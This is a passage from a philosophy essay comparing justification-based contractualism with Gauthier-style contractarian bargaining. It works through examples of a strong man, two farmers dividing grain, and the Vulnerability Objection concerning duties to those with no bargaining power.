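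The neighbour can also object to the reason the principle singles him out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractualism compares a principle that distributes burdens by race with one that distributes the same burdens at random. A person may be equally burdened under both, but he can reject the racist principle because it treats his race as a ground for burdening him and so fails to respect his status as a person. If the valley drew lots for the harvest work, the neighbour might work just as hard in an unlucky year without becoming anyone's inferior. Forst can reach the same conclusion through reciprocity of reasons, since the fanatic imposes his admiration for strength on people who do not share it.

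If we consult only the attitudes of the person with power, someone with convenient attitudes can always pass the test. The man who will never be weak passes Kant's version because he can safely will his own maxim. The fanatic passes role reversal because he sincerely accepts the result. The justification test rules out domination only if the neighbour's reasons count regardless of what the strong man would think in the neighbour's place.

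### Whether the test assumes equality

The strong man can reply that the neighbour's reasons do not count, at least when they conflict with the wishes of someone stronger. A test that counts them from the start presupposes that he is wrong, so it can hardly show that he is.

One of the two charges of circularity is that the neighbour's objection already depends on the wrongness of domination. That would be a serious fault. As Parfit says in discussing Kant, it is pointless to claim that an act is wrong because we could not will that everyone do it, and then that we could not will this because the act is wrong. But the neighbour complains that he cannot decide when to rest, whom to live with or what to do with his own grain, and he can say this without mentioning wrongness. His complaint about disrespect is closer to being circular, since it is hard to say what disrespect is without some idea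 of how people should treat one another.

The other charge, that the test assumes everyone is entitled to object, is true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractualism, the theory is based on the equal moral status of persons, and contractualists do not think anyone can demonstrate what is reasonable from outside the moral point of view. The argument is therefore circular if it is used to convince someone who denies that the neighbour matters.

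This may be less damaging than it sounds, because equal standing to object is a much weaker premise than any conclusion about who may rule whom. In an example of Parfit's, an earthquake has trapped you and a stranger named Black, and rescuers can save either Black's life or your leg. You could rationally consent to losing your leg, since you could regard her well-being as mattering as much as yours, and dying would be much worse for her than losing a leg would be for you. If she is young and can expect a good life, she could not rationally consent to dying to save your leg. You and Black have the same standing, but the rescuers should still save her life rather than your leg.

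Similarly, people with equal standing might accept that a ferryman may give orders in a storm. Someone who grants only that the neighbour may object still has to work out which objections succeed. The rule of the stronger fails because the neighbour has a much weightier objection to it than the strong man has to giving it up.

The strong man also has trouble defending himself without conceding something. If he uses force and says nothing, he has not defended his conduct. If he tells the neighbour that the strong have a right to rule, he expects the neighbour to see the force of that reason, and so treats him as someone who can judge reasons. He can escape this difficulty by addressing his argument only to other strong men, or by holding that the neighbour can follow an argument without having any claim to one.

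Gewirth tried to do without the premise of equality by starting from the rights an agent claims for himself. If the strong man claims a right to freedom because he needs it for his purposes, he has to give up the rule of the stronger, since he would need freedom just as much with a crushed leg.

A sincere fanatic, though, would decline to make the claim, because he already admits that he would have no right to freedom if he were weak. Gewirth's argument therefore seems weakest against the one opponent the other versions could not refute.

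A bargaining theorist also makes assumptions: that only an agent's own ends give him reasons and, unless the theorist follows Gauthier, that bargaining starts from what the strong man can already seize. The strong man will prefer these assumptions, but that is no evidence for them. If someone denies that people are equals, the justification test probably cannot prove it to him. People who already accept it can use the test to work out what they owe to those in their power. It is a further problem whether an agent with all the power would have any reason to listen.

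### Those who cannot ask

Suppose the neighbour has a baby daughter, a brother with a profound intellectual disability, and a dog. None of them can ask the strong man for his reasons or judge his answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Scanlon holds that the distinctive value of human life lies in the capacity to assess reasons and justifications. If the strong man owes justification only to those who have this capacity now, he may owe nothing to any of the three, who would then be excluded as completely as the harvester was on the bargain view.

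Part of the answer is that Scanlon never meant his theory to cover all of morality. Politika describes the theory's subject as the part in which people address legitimate demands to each other on their own behalf. A man who tortures an animal for pleasure still acts immorally, although his act belongs to another part of morality. This leaves open whether he owed it to the animal to stop, which is what moral standing requires.

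Animal Ethics, an advocacy group, distinguishes between who must be able to make a contract and whom its principles protect. The parties to a contract have to understand its terms, but those terms can also protect others. Adults who agree on a speed limit outside a school also protect children who have never heard of it. This leaves open whether drivers owe it to the children to obey the limit, or only to the adults who agreed on it.

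Scanlon suggests that we could ask what a trustee speaking for a creature that cannot speak for itself could reasonably reject. The baby hardly needs a trustee, since Scanlon regards infancy as a stage in the life of someone who will normally come to judge reasons. He also thinks that the brother's birth to human parents gives us strong reason to grant him the same status as anyone else. A trustee could then object on the brother's behalf that pain, hunger and isolation are bad for him. The strong man would have to answer this objection even if the brother could never do anything for the strong man.

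The difficulty is deciding who gets a trustee. We might appoint one for the brother but not for the village well, because only the brother can suffer. In that case, his capacity to suffer gives him his claim, and the trustee merely states it. If we instead appoint trustees only for those we have already decided to include, the trustee cannot explain why they belong. Beaudry similarly complains that recent contract theories either fail to give people with severe intellectual disabilities a robust moral status, or give them one that is merely derivative or contingent.

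Elmore (2021), in *A Critique of Scanlon on the Scope of Morality*, argues that relationships explain our duties to animals better than trustees do. We learn from living with companion animals that we owe them things, and we can infer that we have general duties to any animal with the capacities that make such relationships possible. This seems right about dogs. But Elmore accepts that the account covers only animals with those capacities, so a creature that could suffer but not form relationships with us would still have no claim.

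Gewirth proposes graded rights instead. Full agents have full rights to freedom and well-being, and beings with only some of an agent's abilities have these rights in proportion to how close they come to agency. According to *Challenging the principle of proportionality* (2016), he holds that even a minimal capacity for agency justifies at least a prima facie right not to be killed.

Grading makes some sense for freedom. A child is allowed to choose her games before her trade because she can misuse a freedom she does not yet understand. Grading makes much less sense for well-being, since a baby needs more help than her father to stay alive.

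Gewirth's own argument also gives him little support here. He says that an agent contradicts himself if he denies to other agents what he claims for himself as an agent. But the strong man never claimed anything for himself on the ground that he approaches being an agent. He can therefore deny rights to beings who only approach agency, even rights in proportion to how close they come, without contradicting himself.

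Some of Gewirth's defenders argue from caution instead. They say that because we can never be certain which creatures are agents, we should treat whatever behaves like an agent as one, and protect other creatures in proportion to the evidence that they might be agents. This avoids the contradiction problem, but it bases the dog's protection on our uncertainty about whether it is an agent. If someone proved that dogs are not agents, the dog would have no claim to protection, even though a kick would hurt it as much as before.

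A more direct option is to treat the capacity to be harmed as sufficient for standing. The strong man must then be able to justify what he does to any creature he can harm, in light of what it suffers. Role reversal fits this quite well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hare thought that I could even consider being a stove, a mountain or a tree, but that this would be idle because I could not care what happened to me. If we draw the line at creatures that can care what happens to them, the baby, the brother and the dog all have standing, and we need not decide whether to appoint a trustee for them.

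Many people will object that this puts the brother and the dog on the same level. *Profound Intellectual Disability and the Bestowment View of Moral Status* reports Jeff McMahan's view that a significant number of people with the most severe cognitive disabilities are psychologically comparable to animals such as dogs. If only the capacity to be harmed matters, and similar minds suffer similar harms, it is hard to see why the brother should have a stronger claim than the dog, as most of us think he does.

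One reply is that we should be careful about how many people the comparison fits, since the article objects that philosophers tend to dismiss diagnostic criteria and discuss intellectual disability in a layperson's terms. Gilabert argues in *Inclusive Dignity* that a plausible idea of dignity need not exclude non-human animals, children, the elderly or people with disabilities. One could also hold that the capacity to be harmed is enough for standing while other facts affect what a creature is owed, though we would need another argument to show which facts these are.

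Despite the difficulty, this seems the best of these proposals as an account of who has standing, because it appeals directly to what the strong man does to his victims. But it changes the test, because he can justify his treatment of the dog to other people by pointing to what matters to the dog, but he cannot justify it to the dog. The mutual recognition that Scanlon values is therefore missing.

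### Lacking reasons and lacking power

Even on its narrowest reading, the justification test excludes different people than the bargain view does. The forced harvester can argue, but he has nothing to withhold and cannot hurt anyone. The bargain view may therefore exclude him, whereas the justification test protects him because he can understand and reject what the strong man says. He would keep that protection if he lost a fight, but on the narrow reading he might lose it if a stroke left him unable to understand or reject reasons.

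The strong man also has more control over whether his neighbour has power than over whether his neighbour can judge reasons. He can confiscate the neighbour's scythe, drive away his friends and buy the only other farm where he might find work. Each step reduces what the neighbour can withhold or threaten, so on the bargain view it also reduces what the strong man owes him. If the strong man says that the neighbour has no leverage, he may well be right. But none of these steps affects the neighbour's ability to judge reasons. If the strong man claims that the neighbour lacks this ability, as slave-owners often claimed about slaves, the neighbour can refute the claim by arguing with him.

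The narrow reading is also easier to extend to those who cannot object for themselves. A baby's hunger would support an objection if she could make one, so someone else can make it for her. If what she is owed depends on leverage, a spokesman helps her much less, because he can describe her hunger to the strong man but cannot give her anything to trade or to threaten him with.

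## How morality can be derived from a bargain

A man who cares only about his own ends can admit that he fails the justification test and carry on as before. Contractarians try to give even him a reason for restraint. They begin with people who may care nothing for one another, but who would all get more of what they want if everyone accepted some limits on how they pursue it. If those limits resemble ordinary morality, the man has a reason to be moral that he already recognises, because it comes from his own ends.

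According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contractarians doubt that anyone can ground morality in divine will or in an ideal of human perfection. Deriving morality from a bargain requires neither. Moore, writing about Gauthier, says that self-interest is an unproblematic motive, so if a philosopher can show that moral rules further our interests, it is not hard to explain why we would follow them. Gauthier hoped to generate morality "as a rational constraint from the non-moral premises of rational choice". He assumed that the bargainers take no interest in one another's welfare, though he did not think most people are like that. People may need a contract to respect a stranger's property even if they need none to feed their own children.

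### Glaucon, Hobbes and Hume

In Book II of the *Republic*, Plato has Glaucon set out an early version of the idea for Socrates to answer. On this account, doing injustice is naturally good and suffering it is bad, but the harm of suffering it outweighs the benefit of doing it. After people have tried both, those who cannot do injustice without also suffering it agree to have neither, and they call the terms of their agreement just. Justice is therefore a compromise between the best outcome, which is to wrong others with impunity, and the worst, which is to suffer wrong with no power to retaliate.

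The ten households that exploit one another at random are in this position, so each has a reason to accept a ban. A household that nobody is strong enough to exploit has no such reason. Glaucon likewise says that a man able to resist such an agreement would be mad to submit to it, and he tells a story about a ring of invisibility to suggest that anyone who could safely do wrong would.

Hobbes defined the agreement more precisely and tried to answer the man who would break it. In *Of Other Laws of Nature*, a chapter of *Leviathan*, he defines injustice as the failure to perform a covenant, which is an agreement in which at least one party will do his part later. Where people have made no covenant, everyone has a right to everything and nothing is unjust. This remains true even after a promise, as long as either side has reason to fear that the other will break it. Hobbes therefore thinks that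 justice cannot exist until there is a government that can punish people who break covenants by more than they would gain.

Hobbes then considers a "fool" who admits that people call breaking covenants unjust, but asks whether breaking one might sometimes be reasonable, especially if it would make him powerful enough to ignore everyone else. Hobbes answers that a lucky outcome does not make a reckless act reasonable. In a state of war, nobody can protect himself without allies. A man who thinks it reasonable to cheat his allies can stay among them only if they fail to notice the danger, which he cannot count on. If he takes a throne by rebellion, he also teaches others to do the same to him.

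This is good advice for someone who needs allies and might get caught. It is less convincing for someone with a single safe opportunity to cheat, and even less so for someone who no longer needs allies. Hobbes did not think anyone was that secure because, as he writes elsewhere in *Leviathan*, even the weakest man is strong enough to kill the strongest.

Hobbes also reaches a rule that resembles the justification test. When people make peace, each person may keep only those rights he is content for everyone else to keep. His reason is that people who think themselves equal will refuse peace on any other terms, whether or not nature made them equal. The strong man could accept this rule without believing his neighbour is his equal, as long as he would be worse off if the neighbour refused peace.

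Hume thought that people could begin to cooperate without a government. In his example, two men in a rowing boat each pull an oar because the other does, though neither has promised anything. According to *Hume, Kant, & Nietzsche* (2023), a set of course notes from Pomona College, Hume considered the rules of property just as obvious, since each person does well to follow them if everyone else does too. The comparison makes cooperation over property look a little easier than it is, because a rower who stops immediately makes the boat go in circles, whereas a thief can profit while everyone else goes on respecting property.

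Such rules are useful only under certain conditions, which philosophers now call the circumstances of justice. In *Of the origin of justice and property*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume remarks that nature seems to have been crueller to humans than to any other animal, because they have countless needs and little means of meeting them. They are also only moderately generous. Hume argues that if people were generous enough, or had everything in the abundance in which they have air, which nobody claims to own, justice would disappear because it would be useless. He later wrote, in *Of Justice*, that public utility is the sole origin of justice. His example of an imagined species too weak to make its resentment felt suggests that rough equality of power is another of these conditions.

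Hume did not claim that every just act benefits the person who does it. He asked separately how the rules of justice arise and why we think it virtuous to follow them, and he used self-interest mainly to answer the first question. He described a "sensible knave" who generally follows the rules but breaks them when he gains by it. Hume's main answer was that the knave would lose his peace of mind and his good conscience. Gauthier wanted to show that the knave is irrational even if breaking the rules doesn't trouble him.

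### How Gauthier divides the gains

*Morals by Agreement* (1986) starts from the fact that when each person directly maximises his own utility (the satisfaction of his preferences), the result is often worse for everyone than some alternative. Gauthier treats morality as what such people would rationally agree to do instead, so he has to work out the terms of their agreement.

Two farmers, A and B, can grow 12 sacks of grain a year together. Alone, A can grow 6 and B can grow 2. These separate harvests are the disagreement point. They total 8 sacks, so the cooperative surplus is 4. If the farmers split the surplus equally, A gets 8 sacks and B gets 4.

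Gauthier reaches this division in two steps. First, each farmer claims as much as he or she could get without leaving the other worse off than at the disagreement point. A claims 10, which leaves B her 2, and B claims 6, which leaves A his 6. The claims add up to 16 and there are only 12 sacks, so somebody has to give way. Gauthier then measures what each gives up as a proportion of the most that farmer could have gained:

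relative concession = (claim − share received) ÷ (claim − disagreement payoff)

At 8 and 4, A's relative concession is (10 − 8) ÷ (10 − 6), or one half. B's is (6 − 4) ÷ (6 − 2), also one half. If A held out for 9 sacks, he would concede only a quarter and B would have to concede three quarters. Gauthier thinks B has no more reason to accept this than A would have if their positions were reversed. His principle of minimax relative concession therefore selects the agreement that makes the largest relative concession as small as possible. *The Maximum Claims of Gauthier's Bargainers* (2010) describes the same principle in terms of what people gain. Under certain assumptions, making equal concessions as small as possible is equivalent to making equal relative advantages as large as possible. Here each farmer gets half of their greatest possible gain.

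Gauthier uses proportions because he does not assume that anyone can compare A's utility with B's. This can affect the division. Suppose B can store only one extra sack and any more would rot. A could then gain at most 4 sacks and B at most 1. Minimax relative concession gives A 3.2 sacks of the surplus and B 0.8, so each concedes a fifth of their maximum gain. John Nash's rival rule selects the division with the largest product of the two gains, which gives A 3 sacks and B 1. Each rule has plausible axioms in its favour, so it is doubtful that rationality alone can determine which one the farmers should use. If A insisted on one rule and B on the other, they might fail to agree and each end up with only what they could have grown alone.

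### What each side may bring to the table

So far B has kept her 2 sacks until they bargain. Suppose instead that A can seize them first without losing anything himself. The disagreement point becomes 8 for A and 0 for B. The surplus is still 4 sacks, so an equal split now gives A 10 and B 2. Each still concedes one half, but A keeps the 2 sacks he took from B even though the negotiation itself is even-handed.

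Gauthier tries to prevent this with what he calls the Lockean proviso, after John Locke's condition that people who take land for themselves should leave enough for others. The proviso prohibits worsening other people's situations except where this is necessary to avoid worsening one's own (Lehning, 1990, *Right Constraints?*). A worsens B's situation if he leaves her worse off than she could expect to be in his absence. Without A, she would have 2 sacks, and after the seizure she has none, so he has worsened her situation. A would have 6 sacks without B, so he does not need her 2 to avoid becoming worse off himself. The seizure therefore violates the proviso, and the bargaining has to start again from 6 sacks for A and 2 for B.

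The proviso does not require A to help. Lehning points out that Gauthier distinguishes worsening someone's situation from failing to better it. If B's crop fails and A refuses to share his grain, he leaves her just as she would be if he had never existed.

Gauthier argues that A has reason to accept the proviso even if he cares only about his own ends, because B would not willingly keep an agreement that rewards him for having seized her grain. He imagines masters who want to avoid the burden of coercing their slaves, and who offer to stop if the slaves will keep working for them. Once the masters have given up force, the slaves have no reason to go on serving them. Likewise, if A disarms after settling on 10 and 2, B has no reason to keep to terms she accepted under a threat he no longer makes.

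This gives A a good reason to avoid such an agreement if he really has to disarm. If he can seize B's grain again next year, she still has as much reason to accept 2 sacks as she did before. In this example, A would also get 8 sacks whether he seized her grain or cooperated on fair terms, so he gains nothing from the fair agreement.

If guarding the seized grain used up 1 sack, A would have only 7 without an agreement. He would then do better to accept 8, and B might get the fair terms by refusing anything less. But A could also refuse anything less than 9.5, which is what he would get if they started from a disagreement point of 7 and 0 and split the surplus of 5 equally. Both farmers would be threatening to give up a gain to get a better share of it, and Gauthier needs to explain why rational people would give in to B's refusal and not to A's.

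Gauthier could say that if seized goods counted in negotiations, everyone would waste effort seizing them and guarding against seizure. That gives people who are roughly equal in strength a reason to adopt the proviso, but it gives A much less reason if nobody will ever seize anything of his. The proviso then looks like a moral principle that Gauthier needs but has not derived from A's interests.

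### Why anyone would keep the agreement

Even fair terms do B little good if A cheats after she has done her share of the work. Suppose that if he cheats while she works, he gets 10 sacks and she gets 1. If she cheats while he works, she gets 6 and he gets 5. If both cheat, he is back at 6 and she is back at 2.

A then does better by cheating, whatever B does. He gets 10 instead of 8 if she works, and 6 instead of 5 if she cheats. B also does better by cheating, since she gets 6 instead of 4 if he works, and 2 instead of 1 if he cheats. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Two people who always choose the act that benefits them most, whom Gauthier calls straightforward maximizers, would both cheat and lose the whole surplus.

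Gauthier argues that they would do better to become constrained maximizers. A constrained maximizer keeps to a joint plan if it would be fair and nearly optimal for everyone to follow it, and if she can expect to benefit given what the others are likely to do. To avoid being exploited, she does not cooperate with a partner she expects to cheat. But once she has a reliable partner, she does her part even if she could cheat undetected, so she is doing more than protecting her reputation.

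One objection is that people could do better still by appearing trustworthy and cheating whenever it is to their advantage. Gauthier replies that people are translucent, meaning that others can partly read their dispositions. Cheats would do best if people were opaque, but nobody would cooperate with them if people were transparent. Since people are somewhere in between, whether cheating is the better strategy depends on how often others see through it.

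Suppose all of A's possible partners are constrained maximizers who always recognise a trustworthy man. If A is trustworthy, he gets 8 sacks. If he is a cheat, he gets 10 when his partner mistakes him for trustworthy and 6 when she detects him and refuses to cooperate. A cheat averages 8 if he is detected half the time, so A does better by being trustworthy if partners detect cheats more often than that. If partners sometimes mistook honest people for cheats, they would have to detect cheats even more often for honesty to be the better choice.

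The calculation depends on whom A is dealing with. A may benefit from being honest with a shrewd neighbour but not with a confused old man who can no longer judge character, unless other people are watching. *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit, 2001) also notes that Gauthier later gave up the claim that we cannot deceive others, but suggested that the benefits of promising sincerely would still outweigh the drawbacks. Parfit asks what those benefits are if a person could get away with insincerity. Gauthier could mention peace of mind, as Hume did, but he wanted to improve on that answer.

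### Whether it is rational to act on a useful disposition

Suppose A is translucent enough to do well by becoming trustworthy. He and B agree to cooperate, and after she does her share, he can safely get 10 sacks instead of 8 by breaking his word. Gauthier thinks it is rational for A to keep his word because an act is rational if it results from a disposition that it is rational to have. Parfit accepts that it may be rational for A to become trustworthy but denies that this makes it rational for him to give up the 2 extra sacks.

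His main example concerns two men on a desert island who can read each other's intentions. One regularly threatens to explode a bomb to make the other his slave. The other becomes someone who ignores threats, because that is the only way he can stay free. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first man threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. If a rational disposition always makes the resulting act rational, the second man should refuse to give up the coconut, even though he will die.

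Gauthier at first accepted this conclusion, but he later said that a person need not stick to a disposition once he knows that acquiring it has not made his life go better. Parfit then changes the case. In the new version, ignoring threats once saved the man's life, so the disposition has been good for him on the whole. A rescue party has just landed on the beach, and if he hands over the coconut, he will soon be free. Gauthier's revised principle still implies that he should refuse, although the benefit is in the past and refusing will kill him.

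Gauthier could instead say that it is rational to act on a disposition only if having it is good for us at the time. The man can then rationally give up the coconut, but A can also rationally break his promise. Being trustworthy helped A while B was deciding whether to work with him. Once she has done her part, he would do better to stop being trustworthy for long enough to cheat her. Gauthier could reply that A may be negotiating with somebody else by then, and this will often be true. But as Parfit says, we could break some promises secretly and quickly, with no new agreement at stake.

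Parfit's other example comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man rationally takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so threats no longer affect him. But while the drug lasts, he burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier answers that such crazy acts are useful because they convince the robber. Parfit replies that the robber might already have seen the man take the drug and know what it does. Burning the manuscripts would then achieve nothing, yet it would still be rational on Gauthier's view because it results from a useful disposition.

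Gauthier could reply that the drug would protect the children just as well if it did not make their father burn anything, whereas B cooperates with A precisely because A is disposed to keep his word even when cheating would benefit him. Perhaps acting on a disposition is rational only when acts of that kind are what made the disposition useful. But this reply does not help with the coconut case, because the disposition to ignore threats protected the man by making him someone who would refuse.

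Gauthier also argued that we would do better if we accepted his account of rationality. According to MacIntosh's *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, Gauthier holds that the correct theory of practical rationality is the one whose adoption would best advance the aim of rationality. Parfit objects that useful beliefs can be false. Gauthier himself imagined a demon who rewards people for false beliefs about rationality. If the demon rewarded people for believing that rational people must be called Bertie and wear a pink bow tie, that belief might be worth acquiring even though it would be false.

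Parfit reports an objection by Shelly Kagan to the original version of this argument, in which the standard self-interest theory implies that we should believe Gauthier's theory. The two theories are incompatible, so if the standard theory is true, Gauthier's is false. If the standard theory is false, it does not matter what it implies we should believe.

David Lewis made a related point about nuclear deterrence, that it could be rational for a government to intend to retaliate even if it would not be rational to retaliate once deterrence had failed. Gauthier answered that someone who accepts a policy cannot consistently reject the actions it requires. But as Parfit points out, the policy's success depends on the intention, and the act may be an unwelcome side effect. Similarly, A needs B to see that he is trustworthy before she starts work, and by harvest time she has already seen it.

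It is also unclear what kind of disposition A is supposed to have. *Two Gauthiers?* (MacIntosh, 1989) considers two possibilities. A might have a mechanism, such as an ingrained habit or a hypnotic compulsion, that makes him keep his promise regardless of what he wants at the time. In that case he was wise to acquire it, but keeping the promise does not seem rational or even voluntary. Alternatively, he might have acquired a preference, strong enough to outweigh the 2 extra sacks, for cooperating with people who share it. He then keeps his word freely and rationally, but he is doing what he most wants, so nothing constrains his pursuit of his own ends.

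MacIntosh prefers the second interpretation, which seems closer to how people become trustworthy. Children who learn to keep promises usually come to dislike breaking them, and Gauthier expected upbringing to produce such feelings. But on this interpretation, A's original ends only gave him a reason to acquire different ends. Someone who has not acquired them still has no reason to give up the 2 sacks. The new preference also applies only to dealings with people who share it, so it gives A no reason to care about anyone who cannot cooperate with him.

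Another difficulty is that A and B actually made a bargain, while most people have never agreed to the moral rules Gauthier describes. It does not generally make sense to act on agreements we would have made but didn't. If someone had offered A a fortune last year to give up bread, he would have accepted. But nobody did, so he has no reason to give up bread today.

Gauthier has to explain why his imaginary bargain is different. In a 2013 article, he argued that we cannot all sit down and negotiate, and that following the principles we would have agreed to makes society as much like a voluntary association as it can be. This is an attractive ideal, but a man who cares only about his own ends may not share it. A better answer for Gauthier is that people who can recognise one another as fair partners can settle on fair terms without having to fight or haggle. How often this holds depends on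 whom the self-interested man meets and what they could do if he offered them less.

This may not matter much to B, who wants A to keep his word and may not care whether A is rational to do so. If Parfit is right, the bargain view can still explain why people do well to raise trustworthy children and look for trustworthy partners. It has more trouble explaining why someone who already has B's labour and sees a safe chance to cheat shouldn't take it, even though the view was designed to answer that person.

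### When B has less to offer

Even if these problems have solutions and A is an exemplary constrained maximizer who respects the proviso, B's share still depends on what she could get without him and on what she adds to his harvest. If she can grow nothing alone and adds only 1 sack to his 6, an equal split of the 1-sack surplus gives him 6.5 sacks and her 0.5.

| Situation | Disagreement point (A, B) | Total together | Surplus | Result (A, B) |
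|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each keeps what he or she can grow alone | 6, 2 | 12 | 4 | 8, 4 |
| A first seizes B's grain, against the proviso | 8, 0 | 12 | 4 | 10, 2 |
| B grows nothing alone and adds 1 sack | 6, 0 | 7 | 1 | 6.5, 0.5 |
| B grows nothing alone and adds nothing | 6, 0 | 6 | 0 | No agreement |

B's share of the total falls from a third to a sixth if A seizes her grain, and to a fourteenth if she has none and adds only 1 sack. Yet both farmers make a relative concession of one half whenever they agree. The procedure treats their claims equally, but the size of those claims depends on what each could do without the other and on what they can produce together.

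These two kinds of weakness have separate effects. If B could grow nothing alone but the two farmers could still produce 12 sacks together, the surplus would be 6 and she would get 3. Losing the ability to support herself would reduce her share by 1 sack, even though she contributed as much to the joint harvest as before. Most of the fall from 4 sacks to 0.5 comes from her smaller contribution.

Her needs affect the calculation only through her preferences. If she needs 2 sacks to survive the winter and gets 0.5, she will starve even though A has kept a fair agreement with her. He may give her more because he likes her, but the bargain does not require it.

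As B's contribution falls towards zero, her share of the grain shrinks gradually, since she gets half of whatever she adds, but she loses her standing all at once when her contribution reaches zero. If she can add even a hundredth of a sack, A has some reason to keep an agreement with her, and the proviso limits what he may do to her before they make it. If she can add nothing, she is not a party to any agreement, and because Gauthier justifies the proviso as a condition of cooperation, A has no reason to observe it towards her. Gauthier knew that his theory had this result, and he accepted it for animals and for some disabled people.

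## The argument that the bargain leaves the weak unprotected

Critics of the bargain view think that no theory with this result can be right. Their argument runs as follows.

1. A owes B a duty only if A does better under rules that bind him in B's favour than he would without them.
2. A does better under such rules only if B can benefit or harm him, depending on how A treats B.
3. Some people can do neither.
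4. So nobody owes those people anything.
5. But people do owe them something.
6. So premise 1 is false.

Peter Vanderschraaf, who himself defends a version of justice as mutual advantage, calls this kind of argument the Vulnerability Objection. As Sugden explains in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerablity Objection* (2019), Vanderschraaf has in mind infants, young children, old people with dementia and people with severe disabilities from birth. He thinks that a theory that gives them none of the benefits of justice is not a proper account of justice.

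The last clause of premise 2 matters because of people like the forced harvester, whose work is valuable but who may be unable to withhold it.

The argument depends on whether B has anything to offer, not on whether B can make or understand an agreement. Epicurus seems to have thought the ability to agree was decisive. Buchanan (1993), in *The Morality of Inclusion*, quotes his doctrine that nothing is just or unjust towards creatures that could not make contracts about harming one another. But modern contractarians such as Gauthier rely on a hypothetical agreement, so, as Eggers points out in *A challenge to contractarianism*, they need not exclude everyone who is unable to consent. Their bargain can include a man in a coma who will wake up as the valley's only blacksmith, because he has plenty to offer even though he can't agree to anything today. It leaves out the harvester, who can negotiate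 but has nothing to offer.

### Which premise to give up

The first three premises imply that nobody owes the powerless anything, so anyone who thinks otherwise has to reject one of them. Supporters of the justification test reject premise 1. On Stark's reading, Rawls rejects it too, since he holds that people have claims to justice because they are persons, whatever they can offer.

Other philosophers keep premise 1 and reject premise 2. A might love B, worry about ending up like her, or live among people who will shun him if he neglects her. Any of these could give him a selfish reason to accept rules that favour her, even if she has no power of her own. Contractarians who appeal to affection, insurance or conventions of mutual aid make versions of this reply.

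Hobbes gives a reason to doubt premise 3 when he says that the weakest man can kill the strongest. This may be true of anyone who can plan an attack and use a weapon, but it isn't true of a newborn baby.

Gauthier accepts all three premises and denies that morality, so far as self-interest can support it, includes any duties to the powerless. He can fairly object that premise 5 asserts the opposite without argument. Critics are relying on a moral judgement, but few people would give it up. Most of us are more confident that it is wrong to torture a dying baby than we are of any general theory about where duties come from.

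The best support for premise 1 is probably that nobody has shown a selfish man why he should accept any other duties. Gauthier claims that no rival account derives morality from a non-moral starting point. Even if he is right, it follows only that nobody can prove to the selfish man, from his own ends, that he owes the baby anything. He might still owe it something. To conclude that he doesn't, Gauthier would have to assume that people have only the duties their own ends give them reason to accept, which is very close to premise 1.

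### Hume's powerless creatures

Hume's position is harder to place because he accepts something like premise 1 for justice but not for the rest of morality. In his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*, he imagines a species that lives among us and can reason, but is so weak in body and mind that it could never resist us or make us feel its resentment. He thinks the laws of humanity would bind us to treat these creatures gently, but justice would not restrain us in dealing with them, and they could have no property. They would hold their possessions only by our permission and would have to give up at once whatever we wanted.

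Hume's reason is that rules of justice would be useless here. He says the same about a shipwreck or a starving city under siege, where people may seize what they need to survive because respecting property no longer does any good. But rules of property would be extremely useful to the weak creatures, whereas in the besieged city they no longer help anyone. Hume can call the rules "totally useless" in the creatures' case only because *we* suffer no inconvenience without them. If the creatures belonged to the public, their safety would be part of the public utility from which he derives justice.

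A Humean could reply that Hume is explaining how rules of justice arise, which they won't unless the people who could break them have some reason to keep them. That may be a good explanation, but it doesn't show whether the creatures would have a just complaint if the rules never arose.

Hume then turns to real cases and says we are plainly in this position with regard to animals. He takes for granted the "great superiority" of Europeans over the native peoples of America, and writes that it "tempted us to imagine" ourselves in the same position with regard to them, and so to throw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity.

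Sugden finds it hard to know how Hume would defend his apparent view that the Europeans acted unjustly as well as inhumanely, since Hume does not discuss the case further. The word "imagine" suggests that the Europeans may have been wrong about the facts. Native peoples could fight, trade and form alliances, so rules of justice would have been useful to both sides. But on this reading, the Europeans acted unjustly only because their victims had some power to resist. If the Europeans had been strong enough to make resistance impossible, they would have acted inhumanely but not unjustly. It is hard to believe that their conduct would stop being unjust just when their victims became completely helpless.

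In his remarks about women, too, people gain rights through their influence over those who could deny them. He says that in many nations men deny women all property and reduce them to something like slavery, and that men have enough force to keep this up as long as they stay united. But he adds that women can usually break up this "confederacy" through social skill and charm, and so come to share in men's rights.

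### Whether humanity is enough

Defenders of Hume can point out that duties of humanity are still duties. Sugden cites passages in the *Treatise* where Hume says that a father has a duty to take care of his children and that a rich man has a moral obligation to share his surplus with people in need. The law in Hume's Britain required every parish to support its destitute inhabitants from local taxes, and Sugden suggests that Hume may have seen this law as enforcing an obligation of humanity. On Sugden's reading, justice and humanity arise from different feelings, and neither need bind us more strictly than the other. If so, Hume can accept that the weak creatures fall outside justice and still hold that we owe them something.

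This is a good answer to the charge that Hume leaves the weak with no protection, but gentle usage is compatible with lifelong servitude. A master who wants a creature's house may still evict it, though he may have to do so kindly. The creature also depends on the compassion of the people who want its house. Hume's own example suggests how unreliable this is, since the Europeans in it abandoned both justice and humanity.

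A contractarian who tries to derive all of morality from self-interest can't use Hume's answer, because Hume traces the duties of humanity to sympathy rather than to an agreement the powerful would have made for their own gain.

### Gauthier's concession

Gauthier states the limits of his theory openly in *Morals by Agreement*, in pages reprinted in *Contemporary Political Theory* (Farrelly 2004). He says that cooperation can benefit everyone only if their abilities are roughly equal or complement each other. Humans benefit from horses, he notes, without cooperating with them. Among unequals, one party may do best by coercing the other, and on Gauthier's theory "would have no reason to refrain". We may still condemn the coercion, but we can appeal to a rationally grounded morality in doing so only where both sides stand to benefit.

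Later in the book, in a passage Sugden quotes, Gauthier writes that animals, the unborn and people with congenital disabilities "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". He acknowledges that this conflicts with some of the "plain duties" of conventional morality. He took the phrase "plain duties" from Locke, who had complained that a follower of Hobbes would not easily admit many of them.

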